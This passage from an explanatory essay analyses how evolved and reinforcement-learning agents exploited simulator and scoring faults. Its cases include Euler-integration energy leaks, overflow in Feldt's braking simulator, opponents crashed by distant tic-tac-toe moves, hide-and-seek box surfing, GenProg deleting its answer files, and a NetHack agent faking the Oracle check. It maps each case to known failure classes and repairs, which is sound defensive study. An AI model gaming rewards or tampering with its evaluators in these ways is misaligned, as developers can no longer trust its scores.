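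Robots would also have gained much less from the trick under the published rule. Hiller and Lipson gave the floor the same stiffness as whichever cube was touching it. If the bonds are about as stiff as the floor, the ratio $kh^2/m$ can't exceed $1/4\pi^2$, or about 0.025. A landing could then add no more than about 2.5 percent to a cube's kinetic energy, even without damping. A swift drift fits better with the looser rule that Lehman and colleagues describe. A robot could still lengthen its own time step under both rules, by losing its stiffest material in the published one and cells in the looser one.

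Hiller and Lipson knew that bodies could sink into the floor, but they kept it soft because a stiffer floor would have forced shorter time steps and slowed the simulation. They concede that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases" but judge the overall behaviour appropriate. The compromise was sensible for designing soft objects but poor for robots selected only for speed. Their article appeared after the experiments, so it can't show that the problem was already in print, but Moore and Wilhelms had described it 25 years before the experiments.

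Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, which removed energy from each bounce, and adjusted the calculation of the time step, which reduced the overlap. They also raised the minimum size of a robot, which blocked the easiest way to reach the fault but didn't remove it. Shorter steps and damping were ordinary by then, and Hiller and Lipson's article describes a user setting for contact damping that runs from none to the amount that just prevents a rebound. The soft robots' exploit therefore meets both tests, because specialists had described the failure and a standard safeguard would have blocked it.

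In one condition of the experiment, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for their number of cells. A robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 available positions kept 60 percent of its score, whereas one with four cells would have kept 99.6 percent. A robot that shed cells in this condition would therefore have gained from the lighter penalty as well as from the longer time step.

### Robots that walked up walls

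In the game NERO, players train a team of robots that evolve while the game runs. The game encourages players to put up walls so that the robots learn to go around obstacles. During development, the robots wiggled up and over the walls instead. The developers closed the loophole before the game's 2005 release, and the robots went back to walking around the walls.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain how the bug in the Torque engine worked. One possibility is that each wiggle pushed a robot slightly into the wall and the engine's correction moved it slightly upwards. Another is that the engine had a rule for stepping over low obstacles, and the wiggle repeatedly triggered it. Both explanations are guesses, and the two faults would need different repairs.

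NERO therefore leaves the question about the failure class unanswered. This particular bug was already known, but both tests require knowing its mechanism.

Taylor and Massey had already reported that every physics engine they had used became unstable in some situations, and that an evolutionary algorithm would "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses. They stopped any trial in which their engine produced too many warnings, and any creature that reached an implausible speed. They expected any similar project to need such checks. These checks might have caught Sims's jumpers, but they could have missed a robot walking up a wall at its normal speed.

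### What robots still exploit

The collision errors that these creatures exploited are still a problem in robot training. The survey *Physical AI* gives three examples of artifacts that a policy can learn to exploit: interpenetration (overlap between bodies), spurious impulses from numerical jitter, and contacts that stick when they should slide. Overlap moved the soft robots, and a spurious impulse is a fair description of what launched Sims's jumpers. Sticking contacts are friction errors, which none of the three older cases clearly involves. The survey doesn't claim that its list is complete, so agents may have found other kinds of collision error. Simulators also make collision errors when no agent is trying to exploit them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) found that simulators frequently ejected objects that a robot had placed correctly.

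Some collision errors help an agent without adding energy or letting anything through a wall. MuJoCo's soft contacts let objects overlap slightly, which *Physical AI* regards as harmless for many tasks and useful for modelling a rubber fingertip. But when the task is to fit a peg into a tight hole, the same softness can let the peg slide in where a real one would jam. A policy trained with these contacts could learn a careless movement that works only in the simulator.

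According to the survey, the time step, collision shapes, solver tolerance and contact softness determine which artifacts a policy can find. The survey recommends replaying a sample of successful behaviours with a shorter time step, tighter tolerances or slightly different contact settings, and discarding any behaviour that stops working. Developers should do this before generating a large training set, because otherwise one unnoticed artifact ends up in thousands of examples.

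Replaying the ball thrower at 120 steps per second would expose its exploit. The ball would move 0.17 m per step, less than the 0.2 m over which it overlaps the wall, so it couldn't get through from any release point. The soft robots would also slow down if the replay used the same short time step for all of them, whatever their size. But changing the numerical settings only reveals errors that depend on those settings. If Sims's jumpers were exploiting a mistake in the code for corner contacts, they might have jumped just as high with a shorter time step.

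## Time-stepping and arithmetic errors

Replaying the simulation with a shorter time step would have exposed the numerical error that Sims's swimming creatures exploited, whether or not it would have exposed his jumping creatures. Lehman and colleagues report that his simulator first used the explicit Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but accumulated errors when something moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies, and the energy they gained from the error drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The size of this error can be calculated exactly for a simple case.

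### Energy from the explicit Euler method

Consider a weight of mass $m$ on a frictionless spring. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $x$ is its distance from the resting point and $\omega$ is its angular frequency, so it swings back and forth $\omega/2\pi$ times per second. Its energy is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\left(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2\right)$$

and in reality this never changes. One step of the explicit Euler method gives the new position $x'$ and velocity $v'$:

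$$x' = x + hv, \qquad v' = v - h\omega^2 x$$

Putting these into the formula for energy gives

$$(v - h\omega^2 x)^2 + \omega^2 (x + hv)^2 = (1 + \omega^2 h^2)(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$$

because the two terms in $xv$ cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the energy by $1 + \omega^2 h^2$, wherever the weight is in its swing. A picture makes the reason clearer. If one plots $\omega x$ against $v$, the true motion goes round a circle, and the square of the radius is proportional to the energy. An Euler step follows the tangent instead of the circle, and a tangent always leads outside.

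The energy doubles in roughly $\ln 2/(\omega^2 h)$ seconds. With a time step of 0.01 s, that is about 0.7 s at $\omega = 10$ per second and about 69 s at $\omega = 1$ per second. Sims tested each creature for about ten simulated seconds. In that time, the slow weight's energy would grow by about 10 percent, which is easy to overlook, while the fast weight's would grow about 21,000-fold.

### Why the swimmers twitched small parts

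Water complicates this, because drag removes energy. Sims's simulated water resisted each moving surface in proportion to its area and speed. Suppose that drag slows a coasting part at a rate $\gamma v$, where $\gamma$ depends on the part's area and mass. Over a full swing, each Euler step then multiplies the energy by an average of

$$1 - \gamma h + \omega^2 h^2$$

so the part gains energy only if $\omega^2 h$ is greater than $\gamma$. With $h = 0.01$ s and $\gamma = 1$ per second, the threshold is $\omega = 10$ per second. A part swinging at $\omega = 5$ loses 0.75 percent of its energy at each step, and one swinging at $\omega = 20$ gains 3 percent. Gentle paddling would have looked roughly right even with this integrator, and only rapid twitching paid.

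Small parts can twitch faster. Sims scaled a muscle's maximum strength to the largest cross-section of the two parts it joined, so a small part attached to a big body had a strong muscle for its size. Halving the part's length, width and height leaves the force unchanged but cuts the mass to an eighth, so the part accelerates eight times as fast. It also has half as far to travel, so it can beat about four times as often, and its $\omega^2$ rises 16-fold while $\gamma$ only doubles. A part with $\omega = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$ would lose energy, but at half the size it would have $\omega = 16$ and $\gamma = 2$ and would gain energy. Even if the muscle had shrunk along with the part, $\omega^2$ would have quadrupled, so shrinking the part would still have helped.

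The muscle-driven limbs of Sims's creatures could behave much like a weight on a spring. Sensors measured the angle of each joint, and an evolved connection could feed that angle back to the muscle with its sign reversed, which makes the muscle pull like a spring. The calculation explains why evolution favoured small, fast movements. It can't predict how fast the creatures swam, which depended on the original time step and on how the limbs pushed against the water.

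Drag itself is another possible source of energy. The explicit Euler method multiplies the speed of a coasting part by $1 - \gamma h$ at each step. If $\gamma h$ is more than 2, the drag reverses the part's motion and leaves it moving faster than before. At $\gamma h = 2.5$, for example, its speed grows by half at every step. With a time step of 0.01 s, this needs a $\gamma$ above 200 per second, so it would happen only to very light, thin parts, and it would look like a rapid twitch. Lehman and colleagues don't separate the two possibilities, but both belong to the same failure class because both come from an explicit method taking steps that are too long for the motion, and a shorter step prevents both.

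### Better integrators, and how old they are

Using the new velocity to update the position, as MuJoCo does, fixes most of the problem. This semi-implicit method sets $x' = x + hv'$, which keeps the quantity $v^2 + \omega^2 x^2 - h\omega^2 xv$ exactly constant. As long as $\omega h$ is below 2, the true energy oscillates slightly during each swing but doesn't drift. Above 2, the energy grows without limit, so an agent can still exploit this method using something that vibrates fast enough.

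The implicit Euler method uses the new values on both sides, with $x' = x + hv'$ and $v' = v - h\omega^2 x'$. The simulator has to solve equations at every step to find them, which takes more computation. However long the step, the energy never grows. It shrinks by the same factor by which the explicit method would have increased it, so a creature that twitched would lose energy. But the method also damps fast movements that are physically real.

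Runge-Kutta methods are explicit but sample the forces several times within a step and combine the samples. In the classical fourth-order version, the energy error per step is proportional to $(\omega h)^6$ instead of $(\omega h)^2$. For a frictionless weight with $\omega = 10$ per second and a time step of $h = 0.01$ s, the methods compare as follows.

| Integrator | Energy after one step | Energy after ten seconds |
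|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | Multiplied by $1 + \omega^2h^2$ | About 21,000 times the original |
| Semi-implicit Euler | Slightly up or down | Within about 10 percent of the original |
| Implicit Euler | Divided by $1 + \omega^2h^2$ | About 1/21,000 of the original |
| Classical Runge-Kutta | Multiplied by about $1 - (\omega h)^6/72$ | Down by 0.0014 percent |

All of this was known before Sims began. Leonhard Euler published the explicit method in 1768. In 1952 the chemists Charles Curtiss and Joseph Hirschfelder described "stiff" equations, in which some part of the solution changes so fast that explicit methods need impractically short steps, and recommended implicit methods for them. In 1963 the mathematician Germund Dahlquist proved that no explicit method in the large family he studied, which includes Euler's, can keep a decaying solution decaying at every step length. In 1967 Loup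 Verlet simulated 864 argon atoms using a rule that gives the same positions as the semi-implicit method.

Sims replaced the Euler method with a Runge-Kutta method that Erwin Fehlberg had published at NASA in 1969, which uses extra calculations to estimate the error at each step. When the estimate is too large, the simulator shortens the step. This works particularly well against this exploit, because the simulator takes shorter steps when a creature twitches faster. Sims's published simulator usually took between one and five steps per thirtieth of a second, or one every 7 to 33 milliseconds.

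The swimmers' exploit therefore meets both tests, since specialists had described the failure decades earlier and the repair was a standard method about 25 years old. Sims still had a reason to start with Euler's method. It calculates the forces only once per step, while Fehlberg's does so five or six times, and simulating the creatures already took most of his computing time. A typical run had 300 creatures per generation and up to 100 generations. At ten seconds per creature, that is up to about 83 hours of simulated motion.

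In both of his 1994 papers on evolved creatures, Sims warned that the creatures would inevitably find and exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical.

### The cheetah that nobody explained

HalfCheetah is a standard test in which an agent controls a flat, two-legged animal in the MuJoCo simulator and earns reward for running forward. In Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert recalls an agent that found "quite a flashy solution" to it. Lambert and colleagues had trained the agent with model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan, and had tuned the learning algorithm's settings. Their video went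 viral, and the case was added to DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples.

Lambert presents the cheetah as a case of simulator exploitation but doesn't identify a cause. It can't have been exactly the swimmers' error, because MuJoCo omits the explicit Euler method. It could have been another integration error, perhaps in a joint vibrating too fast for the semi-implicit method, or a fault in the contacts with the ground. Or the integration may have been correct, and the motors simply strong enough to produce a real but very strange gait.

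Comparing the work done by the motors with the change in the cheetah's energy plus the losses to friction and damping would narrow this down. A surplus of energy that the motors did not supply would point to an error in the simulator. If the surplus shrank when the same movements were run with half the time step, the likely source would be the integrator or the timing of contacts. Until somebody does this, the cheetah has to be set aside along with Q\*bert.

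### Rounding, overflow and numbers that aren't numbers

Even a perfect integrator has to round its results. Numbers are usually stored in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent that sets the scale, like scientific notation. The gaps between neighbouring floating-point numbers grow as the numbers get larger. In single precision, possible positions near 10,000 metres are about a millimetre apart.

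A simulated creature could benefit from such a gap. Suppose it is 10 km from the origin and crawls at 4 cm per second, with a time step of 0.01 s. Each step should move it 0.4 mm, but the computer rounds the new position back to the old one, so the creature never moves. At 6 cm per second, each step should cover 0.6 mm, but the computer rounds this up to 0.98 mm, and the creature travels at nearly 10 cm per second. It would not gain this extra speed near the origin. In double precision, the gap at 10 km is only about two trillionths of a metre, so rounding would give no useful gain at any ordinary speed.

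Pilat, Suzuki and Arita (2012), in *Dealing with rounding error problems in evolutionary physical simulation*, demonstrated the effect of rounding in a similar way. They simulated a simple virtual creature for a fixed number of time steps from different starting positions. The starting position should make no difference on flat, uniform ground, which also suggests the simple safeguard of testing each creature from several positions and distrusting any score that depends on the position.

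Rounding is the least supported part of Sims's warning, since none of the exploits described so far clearly depended on it. The likely reason is that rounding gives a search that follows small improvements in the score far less to follow than the explicit Euler method in the earlier example. A single double-precision operation is wrong by at most about one part in $10^{16}$, whereas the Euler method gained one part in a hundred at every step.

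Very large numbers cause more dramatic failures. Nearly all computers now use IEEE 754, a standard for floating-point arithmetic that dates from 1985. Its double-precision format can represent numbers up to about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and a larger result normally becomes a special value, infinity. Dividing an ordinary number by infinity gives zero. Subtracting infinity from infinity or dividing zero by zero has no sensible answer, so the computer returns another special value, NaN ("not a number").

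NaN is dangerous in a scoring program because any test of whether it is larger or smaller than something returns false. Suppose a program records a failure if a force exceeds 360 kN. If the force is NaN, the test returns false and the program records no failure. If the program instead passed a trial only when the force was at most 360 kN, NaN would fail. The two rules are equivalent for every ordinary number, so a programmer may not think about which one to use.

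Whole numbers that grow too large usually wrap around instead, like a car's odometer. A signed 16-bit integer can hold values up to 32,767, and in many programming languages adding one more gives −32,768. The score display in Q\*bert wraps around in decimal. According to Lehman and colleagues, it goes no higher than 99,999, so the agent that scored nearly a million points rolled it over many times.

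### Feldt's aircraft brakes

Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 case in which an agent exploited overflow. Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was trying to evolve programs that would bring a landing aircraft to a smooth stop. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they seemed to work even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The programs were applying such large braking forces that the calculation of the force on the aircraft's hook overflowed and sometimes came out as zero. The simulator then registered no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

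*Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task. The aircraft hooks onto a cable connected to tape on two drums, and a computer sets the pressure on the drums' brakes. Each evolved program received measurements such as the length of cable let out and the speed of the drum, and chose a new pressure every ten metres. It had to stop aircraft weighing 4 to 25 tonnes and arriving at 30 to 100 metres per second within 335 metres. The force in the cable could not exceed 360 kN, the pilot's deceleration could not exceed 2.8 g, and the force on the hook had to stay within the aircraft's structural limits. The simulator added a penalty for each failure, so a perfect program scored zero.

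Under rules like these, the exploit could earn a nearly perfect score only if the aircraft also stopped. Without braking, a 25-tonne aircraft at the highest energy allowed would cover the 335 metres in about four seconds and incur the penalty for overrunning. Most likely, the enormous force stopped the aircraft almost instantly, and the overflow erased only the record of the strain.

Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow but explain that numbers too large to store "roll over to zero", which standard floating-point numbers don't do. This is a little more puzzling given Feldt's 1998 article, which states that the evolved programs could use floating-point numbers and that he had converted an existing simulator from C to Java, which follows the IEEE rules. The article's description of the experiment doesn't mention the overflow, and neither does the one in Feldt (1999),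 *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, which reports more runs of the same system. The story in Lehman and colleagues is still first-hand, since Feldt is a co-author, but it appeared about twenty years after the event.

There are at least three ways in which an enormous force could have come out as zero:

- The simulator stored the force as a whole number at some point, and it wrapped around. This fits the words "roll over", but a number that wraps around can land anywhere and would seldom land exactly on zero.
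- Part of the calculation overflowed to infinity, and the simulator then divided by it.
- The force became NaN. The published experiment judged each landing by the largest forces that occurred. A program that starts with a maximum of zero and replaces it whenever it meets a larger force would never replace it with NaN, so the maximum would stay at zero.

The second and third fit the name "floating-point overflow" better, and the third also fits how Feldt scored the landings. The published descriptions don't include enough information to choose between them.

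The evolved programs could easily have caused an overflow. In half of the settings that Feldt used in 1998, they could include the exponential function, which overflows double precision for inputs above about 710. The length of cable let out could reach 335 metres, so a program only had to add that number to itself a couple of times and take the exponential. No human engineer would write such a controller, which may be why nobody had protected the simulator against one.

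The task was hard again in the experiments Feldt published, which suggests that he had closed the loophole before running them. He carried out 80 runs, each with 1,000 programs evolving for 200 generations and 25 simulated landings per program, or about five million landings per run. He then tested the best program from each run on 10,000 landings. The most successful of these programs failed 392 landings and the least successful failed 3,609. In his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concludes that the task proved too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

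In the later runs, none of the 400 programs that Feldt analysed in 1999 exceeded the limit on the force in the cable, and he suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might do. Given what had happened earlier, this result deserves a second look, because a faulty force calculation would also produce it. The result is plausibly genuine, since stopping the most energetic aircraft over the full 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kN, well below the limit of 360 kN. But anyone using such a simulator to choose a cable would want to check the calculation first.

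The exploit meets both tests whichever of the three mechanisms caused it. Programmers had known about overflow since the first computers, and the IEEE standard had specified infinity and NaN twelve years earlier. Capping the brake pressure at what a real brake can deliver would have been a simple safeguard. Rejecting any landing in which a force was infinite or NaN would have stopped the floating-point versions, and MuJoCo now makes a similar check at every step. Not knowing which mechanism was responsible therefore matters much less here than it does for HalfCheetah, where the candidate causes don't all belong to a known class.

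### Ariane 5

A similar overflow destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket a year before Feldt's programs found theirs. The rocket launched on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The official inquiry's report, published that July, traced the loss to the software that measured the rocket's position and motion. The software tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number related to horizontal velocity into a signed 16-bit integer, but the value was too large. The computer running it detected the error and shut down. Its backup, running the same software, had already failed in the same way. The rocket's main computer then read diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

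The engineers knew that such conversions could overflow. They protected four of the seven variables they examined and left the other three unprotected, partly to save processing time and partly because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. That was true of Ariane 4, the rocket for which they wrote the software, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster. Nobody on that project was searching for an input that would break the program, but the change of rocket produced one. Feldt's simulator likewise worked for the braking forces its builders had in mind but failed when evolution produced others.

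Ariane's computers detected the overflow and stopped, which was disastrous in flight but would have been the right response in a training simulator. Feldt's simulator reported no error and continued with a plausible value of zero. A crash would have ended only one trial, but the zero earned nearly the best possible score, so the candidates that produced it spread through the population.

Ariane's backup also illustrates the problem that Feldt's research was meant to solve. He wanted to evolve several different programs for the same task so that they would fail on different inputs and a majority vote could hide the failures. Feldt recognised that an error in the simulator could still affect every program, because the same simulator was used to evaluate them all. He wrote that it was crucial for the simulator to be free from errors.

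According to Lehman and colleagues, the braking experiment also gave Feldt ideas about using evolution to test software, which later researchers identified as important early work in that field. By 2002, researchers were deliberately using this kind of search to find arithmetic and other run-time faults. Feldt's thesis describes how Tracey and colleagues used genetic algorithms and a related technique to search for inputs that would make a real safety-critical program raise an exception, the kind of error signal that shut down Ariane's computers. They found such inputs, which engineers could use to correct the program before it went into service.

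## Unchecked state and missing rules

Some exploits work even though the program's arithmetic is correct. The program accepts a value, position or request without checking that it is allowed (unchecked state), or it lacks a rule that the designer took for granted. Software engineers, rather than numerical analysts, study such faults. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of types of flaw, can be used to check which ones they already knew about.

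### A tic-tac-toe player that crashed its opponents

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Lehman and colleagues report that most students entered programs that searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network, based on an earlier system for Othello, that took the board as input and produced the coordinates of its next move.

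Coordinates on an infinite board can be any size, so this network used exponential output units. A unit whose inputs add up to $x$ produces $e^x$, so adding 1 to $x$ multiplies the coordinate by about 2.7. An $x$ of 3 gives a coordinate of 20, and 10 gives 22,026. A small mutation could send a move from the middle of the game to somewhere very far away.

Evolution produced a strategy of playing distant moves, which immediately won many games. A distant move does nothing to make five in a row and gives the opponent a free turn, but the opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. If an opponent stored the board as a square grid with one byte per position, a grid 22,026 squares wide would take about 485 megabytes, and a typical personal computer of the time had a few tens of megabytes of memory.

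The network's moves broke no rule of the game. Lehman and colleagues call them "nonexistent", but every square exists on an infinite board. The fault was in the opponents, whose memory use depended on a number that another player chose.

MITRE's *CWE-789* describes this fault almost exactly. A program reserves memory based on a size from an untrusted source, without checking that the size is within expected limits. In one example, a Perl program uses an unchecked number as a position in a list. Perl lengthens the list to reach that position, so a number like 2,147,483,648 exhausts the memory and the program stops.

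That entry dates from 2009, so an older document has to satisfy the prior-description test. The broader weakness, allocating resources without a limit, was well known by then. In September 1996 the CERT Coordination Center, which issued internet security warnings, described SYN flooding, an attack that sends a server more connection requests than it can track. CERT warned that some servers could run out of memory and crash.

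MITRE's recommended defence fits this case less closely. It recommends checking any value that affects how much memory a program reserves, and planning for requests that are too large. A tic-tac-toe program that refused a legal move might have forfeited anyway. Storing only the occupied squares would have worked better, because the memory needed would then depend on the number of moves rather than the distance between them. Programmers had stored sparse data this way for decades, so the exploit meets both tests.

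The students could also have found the crash themselves by feeding the program random input, a technique now called fuzzing. Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin had shown in 1990 that it crashed at least a quarter of the standard Unix programs they tested, and MITRE rates it as highly effective at finding excessive memory use. The evolved network was in effect a fuzzer, with the addition that it kept the inputs that worked.

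### Three exploits in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the MuJoCo engine. Each team had one to three members, and the playground contained boxes and ramps that the agents could move or lock in place. At each step, the hiders scored 1 if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers scored the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. The agents received no reward for using objects, so anything they did with boxes and ramps came from trying to win.

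In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the ground had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders always won by using their head start to grab a movable wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the play area with walls and added a penalty of 10 for any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. If the penalty applies at every step, it far outweighs the reward of 1 per step for staying hidden, but a hider could earn back a one-time penalty in ten steps.

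Running away involved no error in the physics, since a simulated plane can be infinite. The researchers had assumed that a playground has edges. The closest entry in the CWE is probably the one on failing to validate a quantity, because the simulator put no limit on a hider's position. But that entry concerns quantities supplied as input, whereas the simulator calculated the hider's position from a long series of ordinary movements. Hiders used the same tactic in later experiments with a single hider and no walls. They ran off behind boxes, and the teams developed no further strategies.

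Box surfing came much later in training. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get on top of the box, and riding it to the shelter.

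A real person can't drive a box along by standing on it and pushing, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as they push themselves forwards. In the game, agents could push themselves without pushing back on anything. When the agent also grabbed the box beneath it, the two moved as one body with acceleration

$$a = \frac{F - f}{m_a + m_b}$$

where $F$ is the agent's push, $f$ is the friction between the box and the ground, and $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the masses of the agent and the box. MuJoCo calculated this correctly. The designers had left out a condition, that an agent needs something to push against.

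Programmers call a condition like this a precondition, and in 1969 Tony Hoare made preconditions part of a method for proving programs correct. The CWE has an entry on failing to check for unusual conditions, but it is too general to suggest this particular check. The published code for the 2004 video game *Half-Life 2* stops players from picking up an object they are standing on. That check would have blocked box surfing, but robotics researchers did not generally use it.

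The hiders also learned to defend against box surfing by locking every box before building their shelter, and teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a lone hider did. The researchers left box surfing in the game and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. Exploits that require a long sequence of actions, as box surfing does, are usually hard for a score-guided search to find, but the seekers had already learned part of the sequence, using ramps, for an ordinary purpose.

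The hiders' other exploit was to force ramps through the walls, out of the seekers' reach. This is a collision error that a shorter time step or thicker walls would probably have prevented. The same experiment therefore produced a known numerical failure and two exploits that better numerical methods would not have prevented.

### Fallbacks that did the agents' work

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in StarCraft II. A separate learning agent commands each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI commands the other side. In the first experiments, the agents handed their units over to the built-in AI by leaving the controlled area. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards were rising and the team thought training was going to plan until they looked at what the agents were doing.

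These experiments gave no intermediate rewards for damaging the enemy, so an untrained team, which loses nearly every battle, has almost nothing to learn from. Leaving the area changed that, because the agents' side would win about half the time if the two armies were equal and the same program commanded both. Walking to the edge of an area is also far easier to learn than coordinated fighting.

Idle units in StarCraft II normally return fire automatically when attacked. In the published version of the challenge, Samvelyan and colleagues also replaced the agents' units with copies that don't, so that the agents would have to work out their own tactics.

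The boundary exploit resembles a weakness listed in the CWE as "failing open", in which a program that fails falls back to a less secure state than necessary. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder warned against the general mistake in 1975 by advising designers to deny access by default. For StarCraft, a safe default would have been to stop any unit that left the area, or to count it as lost. The match is loose because nothing in the program had failed. Leaving the area was an ordinary move, and the built-in AI worked as designed.

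GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, is a closer match. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which GenProg scored each candidate program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that candidate and all the others. Treating a missing file as an error or denying the candidates permission to delete files would have prevented this. Saltzer and Schroeder had also recommended the second precaution, under the name "least privilege".

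### Goals that only appeared to be met

NetHack is a dungeon-exploration game from 1987 that draws its world with text characters. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used an existing version adapted for training agents. In one task, the agent earns a reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Agents rarely survive long enough to get there, so Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward. They had a language model compare pairs of messages from the game and pick the better one, then trained a reward function on its choices. Messages about events such as opening doors, going downstairs and killing monsters earned the highest rewards.

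An agent trained on both rewards completed the task in about 30 percent of games, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues, yet it almost never left the first level. It did the following instead:

1. It survived for up to thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. In this state, the game displays monsters as other creatures chosen at random.
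3. It approached another monster and avoided attacking it, even if the monster attacked first.
4. If the agent lived long enough, the monster eventually took on the appearance of the Oracle, and the training software recorded a success.

The fault was in the training software, which checked whether a character next to the agent looked like the Oracle. The game itself worked as its developers intended, and hallucination had been part of it for decades. Klissarov and colleagues later changed the check to also require that the agent not be hallucinating. Agents could still learn the task, but they had to find the real Oracle and succeeded less often.

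MITRE's *CWE-807* covers programs whose protection depends on information that an untrusted person can change. In one example, a medical database shows records to anyone whose browser has a cookie (a small piece of stored data) marked "authenticated". Since users can edit their own cookies, anyone can get in. The NetHack agent likewise changed the information used in the check without changing the fact that the check was supposed to establish. A similar defence applies to both. MITRE advises developers to keep a reliable record of the state within the program, and NetHack already had one that the check didn't use.

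The match is still loose. The Oracle check wasn't a security mechanism, and the agent altered the display through legitimate play, not by tampering with data from outside. MITRE warns users of its catalogue not to force a flaw into an entry that doesn't fit. But this entry dates from 2010 and describes a weakness specific enough to suggest the right repair, so the exploit reasonably meets both tests.

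According to Dharna and colleagues, earlier algorithms had missed this exploit, but those algorithms had also missed the intended solution. Klissarov and colleagues report that no method had made meaningful progress on the task without learning from human demonstrations, so the failure to find the exploit is weak evidence that it was well hidden. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle didn't find it either. The extra reward taught the agent that found the exploit to fight and survive, and those skills led it to the existing flaw.

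A small change in the training set-up also determined whether the agent used the exploit. When the researchers reworded their instructions to the language model but kept essentially the same meaning, the resulting agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. Anyone who tested the task only with the reworded instructions might have concluded that the check was sound.

OpenAI researchers made a similar mistake when they trained agents to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Dharna and colleagues explain that if a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use the item, and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it. Some agents collected rewards for crafting tables they hadn't made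 and never progressed to making a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real crafting table. Basing the rewards on the game's own record of crafted items would have closed the loophole.

### Numerical failure or software failure?

Only the ramps pushed through walls are a numerical failure. The tic-tac-toe opponents didn't miscalculate the size of their boards, and a better integrator in MuJoCo would not have added a boundary to the playground. "Known numerical failure" is therefore too narrow a description of these exploits. It would also leave out the endless level in Q\*bert if the proposed diagnosis, a write past the end of a list, is right.

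"Known software failure" covers much more. The tic-tac-toe and GenProg cases fit it closely, and a programmer who knew the relevant advice could have prevented both. The StarCraft, NetHack and Minecraft cases fit more loosely, mainly because the CWE's descriptions assume an attacker and something to protect, but the description still suggests a repair in each case.

Running away and box surfing are harder to classify. "The designer forgot a rule" is too broad to be a failure class, but narrower descriptions imply that designers should limit every position and check the preconditions of every action. Although both pieces of advice are old, following them still requires someone to realise that the play area needs a boundary, or that an agent needs a foothold to push.

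Numerical failures are easier to prevent than missing rules in that an engine's developers can replace a poor integrator once for everyone who uses the engine. They can't supply the missing rules of a game they have never seen, so the person who builds each environment has to do it. An agent doesn't need a new kind of attack to exploit a missing rule, but a designer who has read the entire CWE could still leave that rule out.

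## Evolved hardware and learned simulators

A simulator's program contains every rule that affects the agents, so a designer who forgets to put an edge on a simulated playground can add one later. Nobody has a complete set of rules for a physical circuit, because its behaviour depends partly on temperature, stray electric fields and nearby electrical equipment. Evolved circuits have used such influences, and these cases are the strongest candidates on record for a new channel.

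### The circuit that became a radio receiver

An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator (25,000 cycles per second) without capacitors.

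Each circuit consisted of ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings, 0.1 ms apart. If the average frequency $f$ was above 60 Hz, the circuit's score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings, $f_{\text{target}}$ is 25 kHz and $k$ is a constant. At 60 Hz or below, the score was just $a$. A circuit therefore earned something for any output, even noise. Layzell had found this necessary because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, which left evolution with nothing to improve.

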